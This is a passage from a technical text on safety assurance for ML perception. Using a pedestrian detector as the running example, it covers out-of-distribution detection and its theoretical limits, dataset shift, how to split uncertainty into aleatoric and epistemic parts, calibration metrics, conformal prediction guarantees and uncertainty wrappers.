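| KNN | 99.76% | 0.85% |
| P2F | 70.16% | 93.96% |
| U3HS | 9.51% | 99.67% |

U3HS mostly ranked the Indian scenes as more familiar than the Cityscapes ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of about 90%, but a team would know to do that only if it already had images from India. The two near-perfect results may also be partly due to differences between the cameras, which a filter can detect without recognising anything dangerous.

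Subtler differences are harder to detect. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for the baseline method OpenMax when the familiar images come from CIFAR-10. Its FPR95 is 23% against handwritten digits but 48% against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects.

A good result in one setting is also weak evidence for the next. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five detectors and found that the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detection with 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, and found that a version's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detection worked with it. A team that retrains its pedestrian detector therefore has to test the filter again, even if the retrained model is more accurate.

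*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that these methods measure the wrong things. Many flag an image because the model is uncertain about it, or because the model's internal features for it are far from those for the training images. But a model can be uncertain about a familiar object, such as a pedestrian, because the image is blurred, and confident about a new kind of vehicle because it resembles a familiar one. The paper finds that larger models and more data do not remove these errors.

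According to *OODBench* (2026), research has been moving from detecting new kinds of object towards detecting the model's failures. Detecting failures suits a safety argument better, because an unfamiliar image does no harm if the model's answer is right.

### Theoretical limits on detection

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any method could be relied on to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. They call detection learnable for a class of distributions if some method, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate for every distribution in the class as its training set grows.

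When familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, provably no method can approach the best policy for flagging unfamiliar inputs in every case. For example, a dusk image might come from either group. The best policy is to accept it if unfamiliar images are rare and to flag it if they are common. The training images contain no information about how common unfamiliar images will be, so a method cannot learn from them which policy is best.

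Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones, because a finite training set is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two groups. Fang and colleagues also show that detection can work in some cases, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits for methods judged by AUROC.

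Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They show that detection becomes learnable if a fixed minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if the two groups do not overlap and the probability density of one of them is sufficiently smooth. They also confirm that a lack of overlap alone is not enough, even with no limit on the number of training images. If the familiar inputs also lie within a bounded region, developers could calculate in advance an upper limit on the number of training examples required. Images meet this condition because pixel values have a maximum, but they contain so many pixels that the limit would probably be far too large to be useful.

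The condition about distance is hard to defend for a vehicle, because day turns into night gradually and nobody can measure the distance to conditions that nobody has thought of. These theorems rule out a filter that works for every shift, though they do not prove that a given filter will fail on a given shift. The claim in a safety argument should therefore name the kinds of unfamiliar image on which the team tested the filter.

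### Shift in published safety arguments

The reliability model by Dong and colleagues builds the operating mix into the claim itself. The day-and-night calculation is a simple version of it. They divide the possible inputs into many small regions, and estimate for each region how often operation will produce an input there and how likely the model is to misclassify it:

probability of misclassification per random input = Σ (share of operation in region i) × (probability of misclassification in region i)

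In the reliability calculation, Dong and colleagues take the first factor from the operational profile and estimate the second by testing how the model copes with small alterations to an input. Their argument template supports the reliability claim with a justification for each of the four steps in the calculation. When vehicles begin to drive more at night, a team can update the shares in the operational profile and recalculate. Dong and colleagues recommend re-estimating such parameters continuously during operation.

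The model handles covariate shift well between regions the team has tested, but it does not help with concept shift, because a new definition of "pedestrian" can change the second factor in any region. Dong and colleagues demonstrated the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Estimating an operational profile for city traffic would be much harder.

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) use dataset shift to explain hazardous outputs that developers did not expect. In one example, a detector with good average test results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. They think developers can largely prevent expected hazardous outputs, but will have to rely more on detection and recovery in operation for unexpected ones. Their main preventive evidence against shift is a comprehensive definition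 of the operating environment, together with data that are relevant, balanced, complete and accurate.

Smith and colleagues define concept shift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call any such change dataset shift. The name of a shift type can therefore mislead readers of a deficit record, as the term "data uncertainty" can.

### What developers can assess before release

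| Source of the mismatch | Can developers assess it before release? | What they must record in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Partly. Recordings from the planned streets show today's mix of images but not next year's. | Time, place, weather and camera condition, plus a random sample of images |
| Prior shift | Partly, from the same recordings | The share of "yes" answers, with labels for a random sample of them |
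| Concept shift | Only if the company makes the change itself or knows that it is coming | Fresh labels for random images, with the version of the definition that the labellers used |
| Sample selection bias | Yes, from the collection log | Which images the monitoring system failed to keep, and why |

Monitoring can introduce its own selection bias. Vehicles might upload only the images that a filter flags or that precede hard braking. If a pedestrian detector confidently misses someone and the vehicle drives past without incident, that image never reaches the developers. Some uploads therefore have to be selected at random.

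The random sample does not have to be huge. Suppose the team labels 3,000 independent images from the road and reopens the argument if it finds 40 or more errors. If the error rate has risen to 1.75%, as in the example of the new definition, the team has a better than 95% chance of noticing. If the rate is exactly 1%, it has a less than 5% chance of a false alarm. Rare conditions, such as encounters with wheelchair users, still need samples of their own. (Conformal prediction, a method covered later, also depends on a match between test and operation. General-purpose models that react to being tested pose a further problem, which a later section takes up.)

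Hodge and colleagues expect a system to keep checking its requirements in operation and to log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. This is only possible if the safety case lists the conditions that would invalidate it. For the pedestrian detector, the review trigger in the deficit record could be a night-driving share above 15%, so that the team has time to act before the share reaches 20% and the claim becomes false.

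## Whether a model's uncertainty can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts

When a pedestrian detector makes errors on the road, its developers want to know whether more training images would help. They might help with wheelchair users, who are rare in the training data, but not with a shape so obscured by fog that nobody could identify it in the camera image. Many researchers try to use the model's outputs to distinguish these cases, by splitting the uncertainty of each prediction into an epistemic part, which more data could reduce, and an aleatoric part, which it could not. If the split were reliable, developers could record which assurance deficits are worth the cost of collecting new data.

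*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to decide. A vehicle approaching a possible pedestrian is forced to decide. The split helps developers only with decisions about training data.

### The entropy formula and three ways to estimate it

The usual method measures uncertainty by entropy. If p is the probability that a pedestrian is in the path, the entropy in bits is:

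H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. Now take M models that all fit the training data. For one image they output the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with an average of p̄. Then:

H(p̄) = (1/M) × Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual models, is the aleatoric part. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one model removes the doubt about which model is right, so any remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. The formula averages over all the models because the right one is unknown. The last term, I, is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, or how much learning the right model would reduce uncertainty about the answer on average. It is zero when all the models agree.

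Common ways to get these probabilities include ensembles and dropout. For an ensemble, developers train several copies of a network, each from different random starting values. The benchmark for *probly* (2026), a software library, uses ten copies. Dropout needs only one network, which processes the same image several times with a different random selection of its units switched off each time.

An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible values of p in a single pass. For a yes-or-no question, it outputs two positive numbers that act roughly like counts of evidence for "yes" and "no". If both are 1, every value of p is equally plausible, and the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both are 50, it gives about 0.99 bits and 0.01 bits.

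### Three cases with two ensemble members

The table applies the formula to an ensemble of two networks. The second column gives each network's probability that the path is clear.

| Image | Outputs | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vague shape in fog | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A person half hidden by a van | 0% and 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| A rider on a new kind of vehicle, absent from the training data | 99% and 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

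The first two cases show the appeal of the formula. The averages are the same, but the networks disagree only in the second case, where more images of half-hidden people might show which is right. The first result is still ambiguous, because half of such shapes may really be people, or neither network may have learned anything about them.

The third case is the dangerous one because ignorance is greatest there, yet the total uncertainty is the smallest of the three and the epistemic part is zero. Networks that learned from the same images in the same way can extrapolate to the same wrong answer, and adding eight more members that also output 99% would leave both values unchanged. Brando and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate domain term for unfamiliar inputs. The entropy formula has no such term, so it can reveal ignorance only where it causes the members to disagree.

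### Conflict or ignorance

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that such measures should have and checks the formula against them. One property is that the epistemic part should be greatest when every value of p is equally plausible, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The formula gives only 0.28 bits in that case. It gives its maximum of 1 bit when only 0% and 100% remain possible, even though every value in between has been ruled out.

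Contrary to another of their expectations, the epistemic part changes when the plausible values move up or down without spreading out. Two networks that output 49% and 51% have an epistemic part of 0.0003 bits, while outputs of 0% and 2% give 0.01 bits, about 35 times as much for the same difference. The right output for most road images is close to 0%, so a single alarm threshold for the epistemic part would be hard to justify.

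(One of their criticisms appears to be mistaken. They state that the epistemic part can fail to rise when the plausible values spread out around an unchanged average. Spreading them out leaves the total unchanged and lowers the average entropy of the individual models, so the epistemic part has to rise.)

Their experiments are more worrying for anyone who writes deficit records. They tested ten-member ensembles and a method that samples variations of one trained network, training both on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets. The aleatoric estimate should have risen towards its true value as the data increased, but in three of the four cases it started high and fell. Adding data therefore removed some of the uncertainty that the formula had classed as irreducible.

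Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a school of researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement and so accept the formula's result. A good argument for their view is that if only 0% and 100% are possible, one correct label shows which is true and is worth a full bit, whereas if every value is possible, one label reveals much less. Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic but conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Conflict is probably the better guide for choosing the next image to label, but a safety argument is more likely to need the claim that the model has learned enough about a certain kind of scene, which low conflict does not support.

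### Definitions that contradict each other

Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose developers fit a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error will remain however much data they add, so one school calls it aleatoric. Another calls it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. Developers who record uncertainty as "irreducible" therefore have to name the type of model as well as its inputs.

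Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few terms for all the quantities researchers use them to describe. A developer wants to know how far the uncertainty of the model's prediction would fall with unlimited new data. Mutual information only estimates this, and the error can be large. They consider it more useful as an approximate measure of how much the next few labels would reveal about the model's parameters.

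They also derive the measure of uncertainty from the decision at stake, which makes a large difference for braking. Suppose that missing a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. Entropy is greatest when the probability of a pedestrian is 50%, but at 50% the vehicle should obviously brake. The expected loss of the best choice is greatest at about 1%, where braking and driving on are almost equally bad. An engineer who used entropy to find the hardest decisions would therefore select images with probabilities near 50% instead of near 1%.

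### Can a network learn how uncertain it should be?

Another objection to evidential networks is that no training label indicates how sure the network should be of the frequency it predicts. A network can learn the frequency itself from yes-or-no labels because, with a suitable loss function, the average penalty is lowest when its output matches the true frequency. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines whether the same kind of training can also teach a network how sure to be of that frequency.

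Their first theorem covers a common training method, which averages an ordinary loss over the network's output distribution. This loss is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point, however many examples the network has learned from. Developers can counter this with a penalty, weighted by λ, that pulls the distribution towards complete ignorance. The other two theorems show that if λ is too large, the distribution never settles on the true frequency, and if λ is too small, the false certainty returns.

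Another simulation used tosses of a fair coin. The table shows how spread out the best distribution was, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance).

| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 5.98 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

The developers' choice of λ therefore largely determines the reported uncertainty. At 0.5, the values happen to be close to a standard Bayesian calculation for a fair coin. But for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, the same setting gives 2.71 after 100,000 tosses, a spread more than twice as wide as the data justify. The theorems don't settle what happens in a middle range of λ, and they don't apply to ensembles or dropout.

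### How far the two estimates separate in practice

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tests nineteen methods on standard image datasets. Twelve of them, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, produce distributions that the entropy formula can split. The paper reports the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. A team that picked the images with the most epistemic uncertainty would therefore get much the same list by picking those with the most aleatoric uncertainty.

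Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and models learn less about them. The researchers put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired the entropy of a single ordinary network with a separate measure of distance from the training data. The distance measure had an advantage in their test for unfamiliar images because they had tuned it on the same kind and severity of image damage, and this advantage vanished at the next level of severity.

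Mucsányi also co-authored a newer test with a milder result. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took 13 real tables of measurements and generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the correct value of each kind of uncertainty. Over 312 tasks, the true aleatoric and epistemic values had an average correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from a plain ensemble had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true values. The estimates from the worst method had a correlation of 1.00.

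But separate estimates can still be inaccurate. Across the 17 methods in that test, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method tracked the spread of plausible answers better than it tracked the model's expected avoidable error, which also includes bias. A model too simple for its task can be badly wrong even when its plausible answers differ little. The tasks involved predicting numbers from tables, so the milder result may not carry over to a network that classifies street scenes.

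Two recent methods appear to separate the parts better. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports low correlations between the two estimates on regression data, though a low correlation does not show that either estimate is right. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate was related to the model's errors, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The aleatoric estimate matched disagreement between labellers only where the dataset had recorded it, which is another reason to keep every vote.

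Researchers often judge an epistemic estimate by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red ones. The two best methods in their main test did this almost perfectly (AUROC 98%) as long as the red wines were far from the training data. When the researchers compared only wines at similar distances from that data, the same two methods fell to 53% and 55%, barely better than chance, while an ensemble reached 67%. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared fourteen methods on data with repeated human labels, including CIFAR-10H, and found that the usual tests disagree about which method is best. Detecting unfamiliar inputs well is therefore weak evidence that an estimate shows how much error more data would remove.

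The split is less clear for language models. If a user asks a vague question, the uncertainty is aleatoric if the model must answer at once, but the model could reduce it by asking what the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two categories lose their meaning in such conversations, though they base this on argument rather than measurement. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) finds that most research still deals with single questions and answers.

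### Whether a different measure would help

Several researchers want to replace the formula. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures uncertainty separately for each possible label. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance, and prefers credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. The output for the new vehicle might then be "between 5% and 99%", where a wider range means more ignorance. The paper reports better detection of unfamiliar images than with Bayesian methods and ensembles, but the relevance of this kind of test is in doubt.

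Changing the measure does not solve the third case in the table above. If every member of an ensemble outputs 99%, a range built from their outputs has zero width, and their label-by-label disagreement is also zero. The missing information has to come from outside those outputs, such as the distance to the training data or labelled images of the new vehicle. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) adds a bias term that compares the model with an external reference, but somebody still has to supply that reference for a vehicle.

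As of late 2026, the two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what to call the results. The evidence supports using the epistemic part to suggest which images to label first, but not reading it as the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove. Progress on tabular data makes a better split seem possible, but nobody has shown one that a safety argument for a camera system could rely on without a further check.

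### When a record may call a gap reducible

A high epistemic estimate is a good reason to run a small trial, but a team should not record the uncertainty as reducible until the trial has reduced it. A high aleatoric estimate calls for even more caution, because it may lead a team to stop looking for a remedy, and such estimates often fell as the amount of data increased in experiments by Wimmer and colleagues. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) also advises caution in using the split to decide what data to collect.

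The trial adds data and measures how the epistemic estimate changes. The developers could train the ensemble with none, half and all of a small batch of new images of wheelchair users, then test each version on the same separate set of encounters. They should repeat the training with several random seeds, since retrained models vary, and run a comparison that adds the same number of ordinary street images instead. The network must also stay the same size. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that the epistemic estimate can vanish as networks grow, so a larger model could give a reassuringly lower estimate without having learned anything new.

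The team has to count errors as well as watch the estimate.

| Epistemic estimate | Errors | What the record may say |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Reducible with this kind of image, for this model and these inputs |
| Falls | Do not fall | Not shown to be reducible; check for a shared bias or wrong labels |
| Does not fall | Fall | Reducible, on the evidence of the errors alone |
| Does not fall | Do not fall | Not shown to be reducible with this kind of image; try another sensor, model or definition |

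Suppose the original ensemble misses the wheelchair user in 30 of 300 test encounters. After the developers add the new images, it detects 20 of those 30 but misses 2 people it had detected before, which leaves 12 misses. If the new images had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 gained to 2 lost would occur about once in 8,000 trials. If the comparison with ordinary images shows no similar gain, the developers have good evidence that images of wheelchair users help, though they still don't know how far the miss rate would fall with ten times as many such images.

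A second check shows whether the epistemic estimate changes with noise. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, which adds noise without changing the images. It then divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one, and treats a ratio above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination. Some rise in the epistemic estimate is legitimate, because a dataset with wrong labels contains less information. A high ratio would still be a reason to judge future trials by their errors alone.

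The record for wheelchair users could then read: "With the current network and one camera, this uncertainty is reducible by adding training images of wheelchair users. Misses fell from 30 to 12 in 300 encounters." This supports buying more images, but it does not close the deficit, because the miss rate is still 4% and the team's limit is 1%. A new camera or a different network would require another trial.

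## Calibrated confidence and conformal prediction as evidence

Developers who cannot separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty can still check whether a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. They can also use conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Either result can serve as evidence in a safety argument, but both are averages over many images.

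### How developers measure calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, a fraction p of the answers with that score are correct. Nobody can check every possible score with a finite number of images, so *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) groups answers with similar scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the score. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

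The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

Suppose the pedestrian detector's 10,000 test images fall into two bins:

| Score | Images | Errors | Accuracy | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 9,800 | 20 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0 |
| 95% or below | 200 | 50 | 75% | 90% | 15 points |

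The ECE is 0.02 × 15, or 0.3 percentage points, which looks excellent even though 50 of the 70 errors are in the bin where the detector is badly overconfident. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 15 points and would reveal the problem. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses, but *Socrates Loss* (2026) warns that it can be unstable when a bin contains few answers, so a team should report the number of images behind each gap. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which predicts whether image-controlled systems will stay safe, goes further and calculates a statistical upper bound on the calibration error in each bin.

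The choice of bins also affects the result. In an audit of clinical risk models, *KAISEN* (2026) found an average ECE of 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with bins that held equal numbers of patients. That difference is small, but *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors can cancel within a bin. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 92% and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 98% and are right 92% of the time, the bin appears perfectly calibrated at 95%.

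### Temperature scaling

A yes-or-no network first calculates a number z, then converts it into a probability. Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T before the conversion:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Developers choose T so that the scores fit a set of labelled images kept out of training. A T above 1 moves every score towards 50%. For example, a z of 4 gives a score of 98.2%, and a T of 2 lowers this to 88.1%, but the answer is still "yes". In one of Guo and colleagues' 2017 tests, on the CIFAR-100 photographs, this single constant reduced a network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls the method arguably the most common way to calibrate a network.

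For the pedestrian detector, temperature scaling corrects the confidence scores but keeps their order, so it doesn't make errors any easier to find. If the vehicle slows down for the 2% of images with the lowest confidence, it will slow down for the same images before and after scaling.

### Why good calibration can hide rare dangerous cases

Calibration is an average over all images with the same score, so even a perfectly calibrated score can be wrong for some kinds of image. Suppose 10,000 answers have a score of 95% and 9,500 of them are correct, so the score is calibrated. If 100 of these images show a pedestrian against low sun and only 60 of those answers are correct, the score is far too high for such images, but a reliability diagram of the whole test will not show it. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a single wildly wrong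 prediction may also barely change the expected calibration error (ECE).

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. Each model would refer uncertain cases to a clinician, which should have improved its performance on the remaining cases. For the main model, AUROC instead fell from 0.739 without referral to an average of 0.705 across referral thresholds. The low average ECE had hidden severe miscalibration for individual conditions, particularly the rarer ones.

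Temperature scaling lowered this model's ECE by about 5% and left the 0.705 unchanged. Giving rarer conditions more weight during training raised that figure to 0.764 but more than doubled the ECE. The results vary widely around these averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a team that chose the model with the lowest ECE would have rejected the better safeguard.

### The split conformal algorithm

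Conformal prediction does not require calibrated scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For the pedestrian detector it works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training. Here n is 1,000.
2. For each image, calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the labelled answer. A high value means that the model was badly wrong.
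3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α, and sort the nonconformity scores from smallest to largest. Take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α at 5%, this is 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the team takes the 951st smallest score and calls it q.
4. For a new image, calculate the nonconformity score of each possible answer and output every answer whose score is no higher than q.

If q is 0.2, the output includes every answer with a probability of at least 80%. An image with 97% for "no" then produces the set {no}. An image with 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no" produces an empty set, because neither answer reaches 80%. If q were 0.9, the threshold would be 10% and the same image would produce {yes, no}. Neither the empty set nor {yes, no} gives the vehicle a usable answer, so it must respond cautiously.

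### What the guarantee says

The method guarantees that, for a new image:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the labelled answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 1,000 images and a 95% target, this probability is between 95% and 95.1%. If the new image is interchangeable with the calibration images, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 951st smallest calibration score is therefore 951/1,001, or just over 95%. Using the 950th would give 94.9%, which is why the method needs the correction in step 3.

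The guarantee requires no assumption about the model. If the model is poor, the sets will be useless, but they will still contain the labelled answer often enough. The data have to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent images from the same conditions meet this requirement. (The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal.)

The probability is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but a vehicle uses only one. For a fixed calibration set, coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution, so it falls between about 93.6% and 96.3% in 95% of cases. There is a 48% chance it is below 95%. The team should therefore not claim in a safety argument that this particular detector has at least 95% coverage. To be 95% confident of that, the team would have to take the 962nd smallest score instead.

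A 95% target is also too weak for the running example, because it allows five times as many misses as the claimed error rate of 1%. Higher targets produce larger prediction sets. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) found that conformal prediction with state-of-the-art ImageNet models did not give the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. It links the problem to how often the right answer is among a model's top few choices. If the right answer is among the top five for 98% of images, no method that outputs the top five can reach 99% coverage.

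### 95% overall and 77% at night

Suppose 10% of images come from the night, both in the calibration set and on the road. The sets contain the right answer for 97% of day images and 77% of night images:

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

The guarantee holds and conditions have not changed since the test, but the sets still omit the right answer for 23 of every 100 night images. Some of these sets are empty, which the vehicle can at least treat as a warning, but others contain only the wrong answer.

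A component that never detects a pedestrian can have high coverage, just as it can have a low error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that, in general, no method can guarantee the target coverage for every individual input. However, engineers can measure coverage for each group they know about. *CUBICS* similarly keeps a separate performance estimate for each situation to show where there is little evidence.

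### The deficits behind a coverage claim

Suppose the developers add the claim that "the set contains the right answer for at least 95% of images" and cite the conformal calibration as evidence. The link between this claim and its evidence is a new asserted solution, ACP4 in the table below. The step from coverage to acceptable safety is part of the asserted inference at ACP1.

| Assumption | Claim point | Gap | Counter-evidence |
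|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration and road images are exchangeable | ACP4 | Nobody has checked whether the calibration images match the road | A miss rate clearly above 5% in a random, labelled sample from the road |
| Average coverage is enough | ACP1 | Nobody knows the coverage at night or when a pedestrian is in the path | 77% coverage at night |
| The calibration labels are right | ACP4 | Nobody has measured how many are wrong | An audit that finds more wrong labels than the target allows for |
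| The vehicle can act on the sets | ACP1 | Nobody knows how often a set is empty or contains both answers | Simulated traffic in which the vehicle brakes so often that others run into it |
| Few misses mean little harm | ACP1 | Nobody knows how often a miss leads to a hazard | A simulated drive with 95% coverage in which the set is {no} for two seconds while a pedestrian is in the path |

Exchangeability can fail even when the calibration images come from the right streets in the right weather. For example, the 1,000 images might be frames from only 20 drives instead of separate encounters.

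Label errors matter more at high coverage targets. If 1% of the labels in operation would be wrong in the same way as those in the calibration set, a 95% coverage guarantee for labels ensures only 94% coverage of the true answers. A 99% guarantee ensures only 98%, which doubles the possible miss rate from 1% to 2%.

The effect of large prediction sets on the vehicle can be estimated in advance. The detector errs on 0.7% of images, so to reach 99.9% coverage it would have to output both answers on at least 0.6% of them. At 30 images a second, this would happen every five or six seconds on average. The vehicle could probably ignore isolated cases, but not many in a row.

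The last deficit is the hardest to close with conformal methods because coverage, like the error rate, does not distinguish missed pedestrians from false alarms. Dong and colleagues instead derive a target for each component from a systematic hazard study and fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of component failures. A team could use such an analysis to decide which misses to limit before choosing α.

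### Versions with other assumptions

Researchers have developed versions of conformal prediction for several of these problems. Each needs a different assumption, which should have its own deficit record.

| Version | What it guarantees | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced | The target coverage within each named group, such as night images | The vehicle can recognise the group, and each group has enough calibration images |
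| Class-conditional | The target coverage for each right answer, such as "yes" | Images with a given answer are alike in calibration and operation, even if their share changes |
| Weighted for covariate shift | The target coverage for a new mix of images | The team knows how much more or less common each kind of image has become, and the right answers have not changed |
| Weighted for drift | The target minus an amount that grows with the drift | The team can limit the drift, whose size it never knows exactly |
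| Online adaptive | The target coverage as a long-run average, even when conditions change | The system learns the right answer soon after each image |
| Conformal risk control | An average loss below a limit, such as the share of pedestrians missed | The loss has a maximum and never rises as the sets grow |
| Learn then Test | A loss below a limit, with a stated probability for one calibration set | The calibration cases are independent draws from the conditions of use |

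The class-conditional version suits the pedestrian detector best because it directly limits how often the prediction set omits "yes" when someone is in the path. Developers run the algorithm separately on the calibration images with and without a pedestrian.

Small groups are a problem for any version that calibrates each group separately. With only ten images of wheelchair users and a 95% target, the algorithm requires the 11th smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set has to contain every possible answer. To avoid this, a group needs at least 19 images for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target.

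Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If 10% of 1,000 calibration images were taken at night but 30% of road images were, the weights from the earlier day-and-night example reduce it to about 690. The weighted guarantee still applies only to average coverage over the new mix, so coverage at night could remain low.

Conformal risk control lets developers choose which loss to limit. Suppose the team can adjust the detector's threshold to make it answer "yes" more readily, and wants it to miss at most 1% of pedestrians in the path. With 1,000 calibration images of such pedestrians, the method requires a threshold at which the detector misses no more than nine of them. The 1% limit then holds on average over possible calibration sets. With Learn then Test, the threshold chosen from a single calibration set meets the limit with a stated probability.

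(Adaptive prediction sets, despite the name, do not adapt to changing conditions. They use a different nonconformity score so that harder images tend to produce larger sets, and they keep the original assumption.)

### Uncertainty wrappers

A planner often needs an estimate of how likely a single answer is to be wrong, which a conformal set does not provide. Kläs and Sembach (2019) designed the uncertainty wrapper to provide one. It surrounds an existing model and estimates each answer's uncertainty from model fit, data quality and scope compliance, the three classes that Kläs and Vollmer had proposed. Kläs and Sembach illustrate it with a traffic-sign recogniser.

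A wrapper typically divides the test images by factors such as light and rain, then calculates an upper bound on the error rate in each group. In the earlier test, the pedestrian detector made 45 errors on 9,000 day images and 30 on 1,000 night images. The 95% upper bounds are about 0.64% by day and 4.0% at night, so the planner would receive a much higher uncertainty estimate at night. Checks on location or weather can raise the estimate further when the vehicle may be outside its intended scope. The estimate does not account for factors that nobody thought of, such as low sun, and the bounds are valid only if the test images in each group represent conditions on the road.

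*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods, a combination of them, and a baseline built into the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For prediction sets, the combination was best at adjusting set size to difficulty and at maintaining coverage within subgroups. Kläs helped to invent the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be valuable. For the yes-or-no pedestrian detector, a wrapper seems the more natural choice, with class-conditional calibration as a separate check on missed pedestrians.

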